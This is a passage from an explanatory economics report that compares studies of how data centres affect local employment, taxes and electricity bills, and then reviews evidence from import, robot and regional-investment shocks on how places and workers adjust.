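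Many published job totals come from input-output models, which involve no comparison. As *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains, these models use a project's spending to estimate jobs on site, at suppliers and in the shops where those workers spend their pay. The totals are gross, so an electrician who would otherwise have been wiring a hospital counts as a gain. JLARC, also starting from spending, estimates 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia, of which 59,000 depend on construction and would disappear if companies stopped building.

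### Before and after the first opening

Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, compared counties before and after their first data centre opened with similar counties that had none. In the first three years, employment rose by 0.9% and wages by 1.1%. In the longer term, employment rose by 3.5%, wages by 5%, household income by 1.9% and building permits by 16.1%.

Nearly all of the gain was in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1% and wages by 5.5%. Both effects were negligible in other counties, although *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, a summary from Yue's university, Georgia Tech, mentions a small fall in unemployment there. Yue and Zeng attribute the difference to agglomeration. A city already has the contractors, engineers and equipment suppliers that a data centre needs, but a rural county has to bring them in, and they take most of their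 pay back to where they live.

A 4.1% gain in Larkport, which has 200,000 jobs, would be 8,200 jobs. That is a lot for data centres, which often employ fewer than 100 people each. Some of the gain could come from construction, suppliers and further data centres, since counties that attracted several within five years gained more than counties with only one. But some of it may be growth that would have happened anyway. Suppose Larkport's officials announce a new power line and business park in 2012. Developers build a data centre because of them, other firms arrive for the same reason, and all the new jobs are counted as an effect of the data centre. Choosing comparison counties with similar past growth would not solve this, because Larkport only starts to differ from them after the announcement.

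### Predicting data centres from older geography

Alvarez and colleagues raise this objection to Yue and Zeng's design and try to avoid it with instruments. An instrument is something that makes a county more likely to get data centres but has no other effect on its economy. They use two:

- **Fibre:** how close the county is to a junction in the long-distance fibre-optic network, multiplied by the growth of data-centre revenue in China.
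- **Graduates:** the county's share of the country's urban college population in 1980, multiplied by revenue growth in the rest of the world outside the United States.

Growth abroad reflects worldwide demand for computing, which no American county could have caused. Alvarez and colleagues use the two instruments to predict each county's growth in data-centre revenue after 1995, then test whether counties with higher predicted growth gained more jobs by 2020.

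The coefficient for employment is 0.039. Revenue is on a logarithmic scale, so a county with about 2.7 times the cumulative data-centre revenue has about 3.9% more employment. House prices rose by a further 17.7% of their 1995 level.

Over any given period, growth in China is the same for every county, so multiplying by it does not change which counties have high predictions. The comparison therefore depends entirely on differences in fibre and graduates, and the graduate measure predicts data centres far more strongly. Cities with many graduates in 1980 also had the universities, hospitals and software firms that grew quickly after 1995, and these probably account for some of the 3.9%.

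The size of the effects supports the same conclusion. When Alvarez and colleagues compare having a data centre with having none, the employment coefficient is 0.175, a gain of about 19%. In a county with 100,000 jobs, that would be 19,000 more jobs, which is hard to believe. Data processing accounts for less than 1% of county employment, so even a large percentage rise there would add little to the total.

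To check their results, they compare counties only with others in the same state. This removes the effects of anything that applies to a whole state, such as its taxes or the rules for its electricity companies.

| Outcome, 1995 to 2020 | All counties | Within the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | 0.039 | 0.026, not significant |
| Construction employment | 0.071 | 0.003, not significant |
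| Electricity price | 0.009 | 0.001, not significant |
| Data-processing employment | 0.294 | 0.246 |
| Number of establishments | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| House prices | 0.177 | 0.136 |

The effects on construction and electricity prices almost disappear. The employment effect falls by only a third but becomes too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The effect on house prices largely remains, perhaps because data centres raise prices or because university cities within each state also became more expensive.

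In a revised version of their paper, Alvarez and colleagues replace both instruments with terrain that made long-distance cable routes cheap to build and the points where a building can connect to the cable. These do not systematically predict how counties fared before the data-centre boom, which makes them more credible than a count of graduates. The revised paper still finds gains in employment and wages, along with higher house prices and water use, and electricity prices that rise later.

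### Built and cancelled projects

In revised results published by Brookings, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright instead compare the labour markets around about 1,500 data centres with those around 52 projects that companies announced but then cancelled. Developers had judged both groups of sites to have suitable land, power and fibre, so the places with cancelled projects give a better idea of what would have happened to the hosts without a data centre.

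Over the first decade, employment in data processing rose by 56% and in telecommunications by 43%. In a typical host county, this is roughly 100 to 200 jobs. The percentage for data processing is large because few people worked in it to begin with. If Millden had 250 such workers, a rise of 56% would add 140. Bahar and Wright concluded in *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026), a note on their earlier results, that the gain in data processing reflects the operator's own staff, so many of the 140 would work in the data centre itself.

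Wages did not change, but home prices rose by 2% to 5%, so tenants who did not get one of the new jobs may be slightly worse off.

Telecommunications jobs grew only around hyperscale data centres, which companies such as Amazon and Google build for their own computing and which need network specialists nearby. They did not grow around colocation sites, where a landlord rents space to companies that may have no staff in the area.

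These results replaced much larger estimates that Bahar and Wright reported in May 2026. In that version, total private employment rose by 4% to 5%, or about 4,400 jobs in the median host county, and wages rose by about 3%. It covered about 770 data centres and compared 93 host counties with counties that never had a large data centre. Bahar and Wright revised the findings on employment, wages and home prices as they expanded the sample.

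The new design also has weaknesses. It relies on only 52 cancelled projects, and companies cancel for reasons that may affect jobs. The comparison exaggerates the gain from data centres if companies withdrew because the local economy was weakening, but understates it if well-off residents of a booming suburb forced them out.

### Why the estimates differ

| | Yue and Zeng | Alvarez and colleagues, first version | Brookings, revised results |
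|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Hosts and similar counties, before and after the first opening | Counties with high and low predicted data-centre growth | Places with built and cancelled projects |
| Jobs | Total employment up 3.5% | Total employment up 3.9% for each unit of log revenue | 100 to 200 jobs in a typical host |
| Pay | Wages up 5% | Total wages on tax returns up 5.9% for each unit | No change in wages |
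| Prices | Electricity up about 5% in some counties | Houses and electricity up | Homes up 2% to 5% |
| Main weakness | Hosts may have been about to grow anyway | Graduates in 1980 predict growth of many kinds | Few cancelled projects |

The studies disagree partly because they count different jobs. The estimates of 100 to 200 jobs cover the industries closest to data centres, while the larger estimates cover every employer in the county. A county could gain 150 jobs in data processing and many more in building and catering.

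The studies also measure different events. Yue and Zeng measure effects from the opening of a county's first data centre, but in Bahar and Wright's earlier sample, 47 of the 93 host counties went on to have more than one large site. An estimate for the first opening therefore includes the effects of any later ones. Alvarez and colleagues measure the growth of the whole local industry over 25 years.

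The estimated effect probably depends most on which counties are used for comparison. Bahar and Wright estimated a gain of 15% compared with ordinary counties, 4% to 5% compared with counties that had the same past growth, and less still compared with counties where projects were cancelled. The last comparison also used a different sample and different industries, so the choice of counties may not explain all of the final drop. Still, because the estimate kept shrinking as the comparison improved, the true effect is more likely to be small than large. Bahar and Wright also cite a study of Texas counties by the economist Michael Hicks, which found no measurable effect on total employment.

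The evidence on rural counties is less settled than Yue and Zeng's result suggests. In an earlier version of their paper, Bahar and Wright found a larger percentage gain in host counties with below-median employment (5.6%) than in other host counties (3.3%). These smaller hosts were not necessarily rural by Yue and Zeng's definition, because a county on the edge of a metropolitan area can have few jobs of its own. Such outer counties may do well because city contractors are an hour's drive away.

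### Older data centres and the new AI sites

Most of this evidence predates the largest AI sites. Alvarez and colleagues' main estimates stop in 2020, and Bahar and Wright's data end in 2024. Yue and Zeng can only estimate long-term effects from places whose first data centre opened years ago, when a typical data centre stored websites and company records.

New data centres could benefit their host counties more than older ones did, because they cost more, take longer to build and generate more property tax. In the earlier version of Bahar and Wright's paper, counties that got their first large data centre between 2015 and 2019 gained 6.4% in employment, compared with 2.9% for those that got one between 2008 and 2014. The difference may reflect the growing size of the buildings.

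Planned data centres could also do less for their counties than existing ones have. By Pew's count, two-thirds of them are in rural areas, and Yue and Zeng found little benefit outside metropolitan counties. In Virginia, operators reported investing about $32.0 billion in fiscal 2024 and adding 1,197 net new jobs, or nearly $27 million per job, according to the Commonwealth's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). When many counties build at once, they compete for the same electricians, so a local hiring boom may consist mostly of crews that travel from site to site.

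### Tax breaks and the cost per job

Virginia exempts data centres from sales tax on servers, software and other equipment. In exchange, a company generally has to invest $150 million and create 50 jobs, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). The exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 according to Brookings, or $1.9 billion according to the Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia research group. When legislators renewed the exemption in 2016, its forecast cost for fiscal 2021 was $56.6 million.

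Whether state incentives are a good use of money depends on whether companies would have built there without them. Bahar and Wright estimate that the incentives are worth about 2% of construction investment in hyperscale counties, where power, land and fibre seem to decide the location. In colocation counties the figure is 62%, so tax breaks may influence developers more at colocation sites, which bring fewer jobs.

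The 2% figure is rough. In the earlier version of their paper, Bahar and Wright divided each state's yearly subsidy among its host counties, added up ten years of it and compared the total with construction costs of $1,500 per square foot. They could do this for only ten states, because many states do not publish what their programmes cost.

Suppose a company builds a $1 billion hyperscale site in Millden, receives $20 million in incentives and adds 150 jobs:

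cost per job = $20 million ÷ 150 = about $133,000

This assumes that the company would not have come without the money. If incentives decide the location of only one site in four, the government spends $80 million for every 150 jobs it attracts, or about $533,000 per job. The choice of study changes the estimate even more, so an official can defend or condemn the same deal by picking the study. In a county with 100,000 jobs, Yue and Zeng's long-term gain of 3.5% would be 3,500 jobs, and the same $20 million would come to about $5,700 per job.

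Virginia's own records suggest a cost per job much higher than $133,000. About $21.7 billion of the investment operators reported for fiscal 2024 went to equipment and software exempt from sales tax. At Northern Virginia's 6% sales tax rate, the tax on it would have been $1.3 billion, or about $1.1 million for each net new job reported that year. The true figure could be lower because some of the servers went into buildings that were already staffed, but companies also get the exemption again when they replace worn-out servers.

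### What host counties collect

The state bears most of the cost of the sales tax exemption, while the county collects property tax on the buildings and the machines in them. A county can therefore gain from a data centre that loses money for the state.

The clearest example is Loudoun County in Northern Virginia, where data centres provide 45% of local taxes and 69% of the latest increase, according to the Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). The county taxes their equipment at $4.15 per $100 of value and real estate at $0.805. If the Millden site consists of a $400 million building and $600 million of equipment, and the county values the equipment at half its cost because computers age quickly, the site would pay $3.2 million a year on the building and $12.5 million on the equipment at Loudoun's rates. The total, about $15.7 million a year, is more than $100,000 for each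 of the site's 150 jobs.

Other counties in Virginia also collect large sums. Prince William County's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025) puts data centre revenue at $293.7 million for the 2024 tax year, 77% more than the year before. Cville Right Now reports that officials in the more rural Louisa County cut the tax rate on personal property by 15%, from $2.43 to $2.07 per $100. Lower taxes and new schools help residents who don't work in data centres, so they may be the main benefit where Yue and Zeng found hardly any extra jobs. But a county that gets nearly half of its taxes from one industry risks a budget shortfall if companies buy fewer servers or their equipment loses value faster than they replace it.

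State politicians have started to ask more of data centres. In June 2026, after a dispute that held up the state budget, Virginia's legislators agreed on what Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, calls the first statewide US tax tied to data centres' electricity use. The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire* puts the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. A site that draws 100 megawatts all year would owe about $9.6 million, though the tax has a cap. Virginia kept its sales tax exemption for data centres, and Khalil (2026), in *Negotiators reveal $207B Virginia budget compromise*, expects legislators to reopen the argument in 2028. Maine went further and barred data centres from state tax incentives, although its governor vetoed a moratorium on building them.

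### Electricity bills and the cost of the grid

Yue and Zeng's estimate that electricity prices rise by about 5% applies only to counties where a utility's territory was small enough to link its prices to one place. Most utilities serve several counties, so the estimate leaves out much of the country.

A study of whole states reached the opposite result. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that data centres lowered household electricity prices between 2015 and 2024, by about 0.4% for each 10% increase in data-centre capacity. The average household lived in a state where capacity grew by 160% between 2019 and 2024, which would have made its price about 6% lower than otherwise. Their instrument is the length of motorway that the federal government planned in each state in 1947, presumably because fibre-optic cables often follow motorways.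 It predicts data centres only weakly, but they used a test that allows for this. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities help to fund.

A large new customer can lower everyone's electricity price because the cost of wires and power stations is mostly fixed. Suppose Millden's utility spends $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours, at an average price of 10 cents, and a data centre buys another 500 million. The average price falls to 8.7 cents if serving the data centre adds $30 million to the utility's yearly costs, but rises to 12 cents if it requires new lines and power stations that add $80 million.

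Other customers can end up paying more even when the average price falls. In the cheaper case, where total costs are $130 million, a data centre that negotiated a price of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour would pay $20 million. The other customers would cover the remaining $110 million at 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, a cent more than before. Watten and colleagues found no sign that households generally subsidise large customers this way, but their evidence is a correlation across states and could miss particular contracts. State regulators decide how utilities divide these costs, and the rules vary by state.

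Watten and colleagues warn that their result could reverse if utilities can't add supply quickly enough. This seems to have happened in PJM, the grid that serves 65 million people in 13 states. According to Brookings, the grid's bill for power supply rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion within a year, and data centres caused nearly two-thirds of the increase. That share comes to about $8 billion, or roughly $125 a person if customers paid all of it. The higher charges began in June 2025, after Watten and colleagues' data end. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge intended to protect other customers from such costs.

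Studies that compare neighbouring counties will miss most of the effect of data centres on electricity bills, because the counties share a grid and their bills rise together. A household in Ohio can pay for power stations that supply a data centre in Loudoun County, Virginia, while the property tax from that data centre pays for Loudoun's schools.

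## Natural experiments from earlier shocks: imports, robots and digital technology

The data since 2023 cover too few years to show whether a region recovers from AI. Longer data exist for Chinese imports, industrial robots and digital technology, each of which hit some regions much harder than others because of what those regions already produced. These differences gave economists natural experiments, in which they could compare regions without having assigned them to groups.

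### Chinese imports as a test of regional adjustment

Between 1991 and 2007, Chinese products rose from 0.6% to 4.6% of American spending on goods, while the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell from 12.6% to 8.4%. Many economists had expected little damage to any one town because they thought laid-off workers would find work in other industries or move away. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) tested this by using a shift-share design to compare US commuting zones.

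Two areas with the same number of factory jobs could face very different levels of competition from Chinese imports. By 2007 China supplied over 40% of US imports of luggage and toys, so a town that made suitcases was far more exposed than one that made products China hardly exported. The overall size of local manufacturing accounted for only about a quarter of the differences in exposure between areas.

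Imports can also rise because demand grows at home. A boom in demand for furniture, for example, brings in more Chinese furniture but also helps American furniture makers. Autor, Dorn and Hanson therefore used China's sales to other rich countries to predict American imports in each industry. This would mislead them if demand had risen in all the rich countries at once, but methods less vulnerable to that problem gave similar results.

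"The China Syndrome" (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared a US area more exposed to Chinese imports than three-quarters of the others with an area more exposed than only one-quarter. Between 2000 and 2007, the more exposed area lost an extra 4.5% of its manufacturing jobs. Its employment rate fell by an extra 0.8 percentage points and its average weekly pay by an extra 0.8%, and more of its residents claimed disability and other benefits. The population of exposed areas hardly changed in response. Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007.

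These data count whoever lives in an area at each date, so they cannot show what became of the suitcase makers themselves.

### Places that recovered and workers who did not

To find out what happened to the original workers, the same three economists, with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, followed individuals through payroll records from 43 states between 2000 and 2019. In *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), they measure effects per standard deviation of exposure, which is roughly the difference between an average area and one more exposed than 80% to 90% of the others.

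Nationally in 2000, about 75,000 of every 100,000 working-age residents had jobs, including about 10,600 in factories. The estimates imply that an area with 100,000 working-age residents and a similar job mix, but one standard deviation more exposed than average, had 1,380 fewer factory jobs and 3,490 more jobs of other kinds by 2019 than an average area. This is a net gain of 2,110 jobs, all of it after 2010.

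Yet the share of its residents in work was about 1 percentage point lower. Both can be true because the population grew. With 77,110 jobs and an employment rate of 74%, the area must have had about 104,200 working-age residents. The fall in the employment rate was 1.4 points and statistically significant in 2010, but the gap remaining in 2019 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The new jobs generally paid less than the old ones. Over half of the added jobs were in health and education, and most of the rest were in shops and restaurants. More than 80% of the lost factory jobs had paid in the middle or top third of the national wage range, whereas 62% of the net gain in jobs was in the bottom third and only 6% in the top.

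Most of the people who filled the new jobs were either under 18 in 2000 or immigrants in their first recorded American job. Workers moving out of manufacturing accounted for only about 200 of the 3,490 extra jobs in the example. More than half of the decline in factory work came from young people not taking factory jobs they would otherwise have taken.

In the more exposed areas, the original factory workers' employment rate was about 1 point lower by 2010, but most of that gap had closed by 2019. Autor and colleagues call the fall permanent in their summary of these results, but that description fits their estimates of job quality better than their estimates of employment. Workers who started in the bottom or middle third of earnings were less likely to reach the top third, and those from the middle were more likely to drop to the bottom. Some lost ground even though they stayed in the same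 factory town and industry. Workers who started in the top third had regained nearly all of their lost jobs by 2019, at similar pay.

A job subsidy in such an area in 2012 would therefore have helped many people who had never worked in a factory. It could also have helped the older workers, because so few of them had left.

### Why few displaced workers moved

Workers in areas exposed to competition from China became less likely to take a job elsewhere, the opposite of what the Rosen-Roback model and most trade models assume. By 2019, about 290 fewer people in the example area had left for a job in another area, and about 580 fewer had arrived from a job in another area. Migration therefore shrank the local workforce, but only because fewer people moved in.

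Autor and colleagues give three possible reasons why people stayed. Workers may have lacked savings or wanted to remain near relatives. Falling rents and steady benefits may have made staying more affordable. Or the places where they would have looked for work may have been losing factories too. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, though the drop in arrivals suggests that trouble in one area also discourages people from leaving others.

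College graduates moved both into and out of exposed areas more often. Studies of coal booms and of mass layoffs have also found that less-educated Americans sometimes move after a local shock. Still, in most countries that Barreto and colleagues cover, fewer than 3% of people change region in a year.

Workers who stayed may also have helped exposed towns recover. As former factory workers retired, their federal pensions and health insurance brought in outside money, which paid for nurses and carers, whose children needed teachers. Autor and colleagues suggest this explanation but have not tested it. If it is right, it matters a good deal for AI, because a 30-year-old programmer who loses her job will not start drawing a federal pension for more than 30 years.

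### The same test in Europe and Canada

Barreto and colleagues applied the method to Canada and nine Western European countries. They also included imports from Central and Eastern Europe, which grew as the European Union expanded in 2004 and 2007. The table shows the effect by 2018 of one standard deviation of exposure, in percentage points of the initial working-age population.

| | Manufacturing jobs lost | Other jobs gained | Net change in jobs | When other jobs made up the loss |
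|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | From 2015 |
| Germany alone | 1.0 | 2.1 | +1.1 | From the start |
| United States | 1.25 to 1.4 | 2.7 | +1.4 | From 2013 |
| Canada | 0.4 | None | Negative | Not by 2018 |

The American loss is given as a range because Barreto and colleagues report 1.25 points in their summary and 1.4 in their main text. The lower figure is probably for 2018, when a gain of 2.7 and a net change of 1.4 imply a loss of about 1.3. The higher figure is probably for 2019, since Autor and colleagues report a loss of 1.38 points by that year. Manufacturing employed 10.6% of working-age Americans in 2000, so a loss of 1.38 points is 13% of factory jobs. Both groups round this to one in seven, though it is closer to one in eight.

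Barreto and colleagues estimate the loss at one in ten manufacturing jobs in Western Europe and one in 23 in Canada. The European estimate depends on their figure that manufacturing employed 5% of working-age adults there in 2002, which looks low for a group that includes Germany and Italy. If the true share was 10%, the same loss would be one job in twenty. A standard deviation also represents a different amount of competition in each country, because it depends on how much competition varies between that country's regions. The table is therefore better evidence on the timing of recovery than on which country suffered most.

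Germany recovered fastest partly because it sold machinery to the countries that were sending it cheap goods. Trade with China and Eastern Europe, including both exports and imports, created more German manufacturing jobs than it destroyed. In Japan, many of the imports were components, which made firms more productive and led them to hire.

The finding that few workers move also holds in Western Europe. Moves from factories to other local jobs accounted for 12% of the manufacturing decline there and 14% in the United States. Moves between regions accounted for 13% and 15%. In both places, most of the change came from people entering and leaving work. In Western Europe, the new workers included many migrants from Central and Eastern Europe, who gained full access to most western labour markets only between 2011 and 2014. The split between retirement and joblessness is less reliable for Western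 Europe, because the method assumes that everyone retires at 65 and many Europeans stop working earlier.

### Industrial robots

Robots are a closer parallel to AI than imports are, because they replace workers inside firms that stay in business. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared US commuting zones between 1990 and 2007, using each area's industry mix to predict how many robots its factories would install. They found that areas with more robots lost jobs and wages, mostly in manufacturing, and gained few service jobs. Before 1990, the most exposed areas had followed a similar path to other areas, which makes it less likely that robots arrived in places already in decline.

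MIT Sloan reports estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the US employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, and that robots had eliminated about 400,000 US jobs. The effect is larger in the areas that install the robots, presumably because the rest of the country benefits from cheaper goods without losing the jobs. Applying the results from one factory town to the whole country would therefore overstate the national loss.

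In Germany, by contrast, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, whose work Barreto and colleagues summarise, estimate that robots reduced manufacturing employment in exposed regions but not total employment, because service jobs made up the difference. Many existing workers changed roles within the same firm, and the loss fell mainly on young people entering the labour market. Barreto and colleagues suggest that vocational training, promotion within firms and negotiation with unions helped. If they are right, robots can lead to layoffs in one country but mainly reduce hiring in another, so American evidence on robots is a poor guide to what AI will do in Bavaria.

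### Digital technology

Barreto and colleagues also studied a shock that includes early AI. They measured each region's exposure by counting worldwide patents in 40 digital technologies from 2012 to 2021, matching each patent to industries by its wording, and weighting these counts by the region's industry mix in 2010. In both Europe and the United States, a region one standard deviation more exposed gained extra employment equal to 0.4% of its initial working-age population between 2012 and 2017.

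The Canadian gain was 2.0 points. But Barreto and colleagues advise treating it with caution because of data problems and because Montréal, Toronto and Vancouver, where much of Canada's digital industry is located, were already growing quickly.

Most of the gains were in business services and non-routine jobs. Regions exposed to the technologies most relevant to routine manual work lost routine manual jobs, except in Germany. The decline came entirely from people leaving employment, while the gains came mostly from people entering it, many of them straight from education. Small and medium-sized firms made most of the cuts, while large and small firms shared the hiring. As with imports, a region could gain jobs while its displaced workers stayed out of work.

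The positive result is weaker evidence than the import studies. It relies on patents, which don't show what technology local firms bought, and some of the patents date from after 2017, when the employment data end. Regions with many software and finance firms were also likely to grow in the 2010s for other reasons, although Barreto and colleagues allow for earlier employment trends. They also note that their analysis does not capture recent developments in AI.

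### How far AI resembles these shocks

Imports and robots hit factory towns, while the exposure maps show AI exposure concentrated in cities with many office jobs. Large cities should recover more easily because they have more kinds of employer, and Barreto and colleagues cite evidence that cities with more graduates recovered better from the loss of factories. San Jose, an extreme case, was highly exposed to Chinese competition through its computer hardware industry, but it gained so many well-paid jobs outside manufacturing that Autor and colleagues left it out of their estimates as an outlier.

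Graduates helped cities recover from earlier shocks because growing industries wanted to hire them. In Europe, the jobs that replaced factory work were mostly in public services and in business services such as software, finance and law. If AI reduces hiring in business services, office cities lose one of the two main sources of new jobs that helped industrial regions recover. Health and education would remain, but they depend heavily on public money, and a city collects less tax when its best-paid residents lose their jobs.

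The workers most exposed to AI are, on average, better off than factory workers were, so each should be harmed less. After the import shock, the highest earners recovered most of their losses within two decades, and Barreto and colleagues cite earlier American research finding that high earners changed industry more readily and lost less income. Graduates are also more likely to move to another area. Moving would help a laid-off programmer in Larkport, but Larkport could then lose residents, which exposed factory areas mostly did not. A claims clerk in Millden has less adaptive capacity and is more like the factory workers of 2000, so the import studies probably describe her prospects better than the programmer's.

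AI could also affect many occupations at once, which makes the outlook worse. More than 90% of the manufacturing jobs that exposed areas lost to Chinese competition were in a third of the sector, which included textiles, furniture and electronics. Hospitals, schools and shops kept hiring. AI can do some of the clerical work in all of those workplaces, in every region. If factory workers stayed put partly because other towns were in the same trouble, displaced clerks will have more reason to stay.

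This breadth would also hide some of the damage from researchers, because shift-share studies miss any loss that all areas share.

Speed matters because much of the adjustment came from one generation replacing another. If 3% of the people in an occupation retire or leave each year and employers don't replace them, the occupation shrinks by 19% in seven years without layoffs. To shrink it that much in two years, employers would also have to dismiss about 13 of every 100 workers. The import shock was fast, with China's share of the US market for manufactured goods rising from 2.0% in 2000 to 7.9% in 2007, and exposed areas took more than a decade to replace the lost jobs. Business use of AI is growing faster than that, but businesses can use AI without replacing people. So far the clearest losses are among young workers, as the Dallas Fed found, which resembles slow generational change more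 than mass dismissal.

Remote work has no counterpart in the earlier shocks. A displaced clerk in Millden could take a job with a firm in another state without selling her house, so she would lose less by staying than a furniture maker did in 2005. But she would compete for that job with displaced clerks from everywhere else, and Millden's insurer could fill its few remaining posts from anywhere. Local losses would spread more thinly across the country, as economists wrongly expected with Chinese imports. They would also be harder to trace. Autor and colleagues assign each worker to the employer's location, so if a Larkport firm dismissed a programmer who worked from home 300 miles away, data like theirs would place the lost job in Larkport.

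Firms can buy AI as a tool as well as compete against it. Chinese toys competed with an American toy factory's products, while Chinese components gave a Japanese manufacturer cheaper inputs. A Millden design studio that buys AI gains like the Japanese manufacturer if lower costs bring it more customers, but loses like the American factory if its customers use AI to do the designs themselves. The same software could help one firm and hurt another on the same street, and a shift-share study that gives their industry a single exposure score would average the two effects.

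## Long-run evaluations of public investment in poorer regions

American areas that lost factories to Chinese competition took more than a decade to replace the jobs. In the British towns that deindustrialisation hit hardest in the 1970s, the share of men in work fell by around 10 percentage points. By 2011 those towns had recovered only about a tenth of that loss, according to research that the OECD summarises. About 70% of the OECD regions that were in the poorest quarter by output per person in 2000 were still there in 2020.

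Governments have sometimes invested far more in poorer regions than ordinary job subsidies provide, hoping that the regions would keep growing after the money stopped. Economists can now test whether that growth lasted because several of the largest programmes ended decades ago. The best studies compare similar places where only one received aid because of an accident of law, war or map-making.

### Dams and roads in the Tennessee Valley

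The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a corporation owned by the US federal government, built dams, roads and a 650-mile canal in a region that was among the poorest in the country in 1933. Federal funding totaled about $20 billion in year-2000 dollars, and almost three-quarters of it arrived between 1940 and 1958. At its peak in the early 1950s, the subsidy was worth about 10% of a typical household's income. In 1959 Congress required the TVA to pay for its own power system, and the subsidy soon became negligible.

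President Roosevelt wanted authorities like the TVA in other regions. Congress seemed likely to create them in 1937 and again in 1945, but the bills failed for political reasons. *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013) compares the TVA's 163 counties with the 828 that those authorities would have covered. After adjustment for conditions in 1920 and 1930, the two groups had grown at similar rates from 1900 to 1940. Comparisons with the rest of the South and the rest of the country gave similar results.

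Between 1940 and 1960, farm employment grew 11.9 percentage points a decade faster in the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) counties than in the comparison counties, and factory employment grew 9.7 points faster. After the subsidies ended, farm employment grew 13 to 16 points a decade more slowly than elsewhere, erasing the earlier gain. Factory employment kept growing about 3 points a decade faster until 2000, when the data end. Factory wages hardly changed, but factories paid more than farms, so family incomes rose. Cheap electricity may not explain all of this, since another researcher found that TVA power contracts had only a limited effect on factory output.

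Kline and Moretti attribute the difference to agglomeration, because factories make their neighbours more productive and farms generally do not. Even so, they found no threshold beyond which a county would stay industrial without help, so they expect the factory gains to disappear eventually as the original dams and roads wear out. Forty years of faster growth is a good result for a public programme, but supporters of a "big push" aim for permanent change.

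They also estimated how much of the valley's gain came at the expense of other regions. The new infrastructure made local factories about 8.7% more productive between 1940 and 1960, enough to raise productivity in US manufacturing as a whole by about 0.3%. They value this national gain at $23.8 billion or more, compared with a federal cost of $17.3 billion.

Other counties lost about as much as the valley gained from having factories close together, because a 10% increase in the density of factory workers raised demand for labour by 4% to 4.7% in every kind of county. The gains therefore cancelled out nationally, as they did when a subsidy moved 1,000 workers from Larkport to Millden.

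### War plants and the children who grew up near them

During the Second World War, the US military wanted new aircraft, steel and explosives plants away from the big industrial cities, where an attack or a bottleneck could halt production. Companies would not pay for huge factories in places with doubtful peacetime value, so the government spent $7 billion building new plants itself. After the war it sold many of them to private firms, typically for about 40% of their cost. Officials chose sites in a hurry and often for odd reasons. Ford's Willow Run bomber plant went to Ypsilanti, Michigan, because the company offered land there from a charitable farm camp.

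This haste helps researchers because it made the choice of places close to random. *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development* (Garin and Rothbaum, 2024) compares 90 counties that received plants costing at least $10 million with 1,400 others, adjusting for population. It excludes the 100 counties with the most factory workers. Before the war, the two groups had similar incomes and amounts of manufacturing.

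By 1970, the counties with plants had 30% more manufacturing employment and 20% more people than they would otherwise have had, and their median family income was 7% to 8% higher. Factory pay was about 10% higher and stayed high for the rest of the century. By 2000, manufacturing's share of local jobs was no larger than in the comparison counties, but the counties with plants still had about 20% more people. Plants that cost between $1 million and $10 million had no detectable effect, although they may have had a small one.

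Job counts like these don't show whether newcomers took the jobs. Garin and Rothbaum used Social Security records to find people born in these counties before the war, then looked at their tax returns between 1969 and 1984, wherever they lived by then. Men born in counties that got a plant earned about $1,200 (2.5%) more a year in 2020 dollars. Men whose parents had been among the poorest gained about $1,800, while the sons of the highest earners gained nothing. Women's own earnings did not rise.

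The rise in earnings came from men who stayed in their home county and could get its better-paid factory jobs. Those who left earned about the same as men who left the comparison counties. Better childhoods, for example if the plants paid for better schools, are a less likely explanation, because the youngest children spent more of their childhood near a plant but did not gain the most. The sons of the poorest parents did stay in school about a quarter of a year longer, but extra schooling accounts for less than half of the rise in earnings.

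Over 20 years, a gain of $1,200 a year for nearly 1.2 million men comes to about $29 billion, compared with the roughly $60 billion the government invested. Garin and Rothbaum think the total benefit to local people probably exceeded the cost, since the $29 billion leaves out older workers, children born after 1940 and people in neighbouring counties, who also seem to have gained. They do not claim that the country as a whole gained, because companies might have created similar jobs elsewhere.

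Garin (2025), in *Do Place-Based Industrial Interventions Help "Left-Behind" Workers?*, explains why a government would struggle to repeat this result. The wartime plants had to start production quickly with whoever lived nearby, so managers designed the work for untrained people and taught them on the job. By 1946, union contracts covered more than 80% of production workers in war-related industries, which faced little foreign competition for years afterwards. Garin and Rothbaum found no comparable effect on local wages from large private plants that opened in the 1980s and 1990s. Garin's examples of modern industrial policy, such as battery and chip factories, rely more on specialists and automation. AI is even less like the wartime case, since laboratories hire mostly specialists and data centres hire few people.

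### West Germany's border strip

After 1945, the Iron Curtain cut off towns in the east of West Germany from nearby markets, and politicians feared their residents would leave. A 1971 law gave special aid to every district with at least half of its area or population within 40 kilometres of the East German or Czechoslovak border. Firms there could get grants of up to 25% of an investment, and tax deductions could raise the total subsidy to about half. The government also paid for roads, housing and day-care centres. Estimates of the cost in the 1980s range from €1.3 billion to €2.5 billion a year in 2010 prices, or €194 to €373 per resident. The aid ended in 1994, after reunification shifted the government's attention to the former East Germany.

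von Ehrlich and Seidel (2016), in *The persistent effects of place-based policy*, compared municipalities just inside the aided strip with municipalities just outside it. This approach, called a regression discontinuity design, assumes that places a few kilometres apart would have developed alike if the line had run elsewhere. They also made a second comparison, of districts that narrowly met or missed the 40-kilometre rule.

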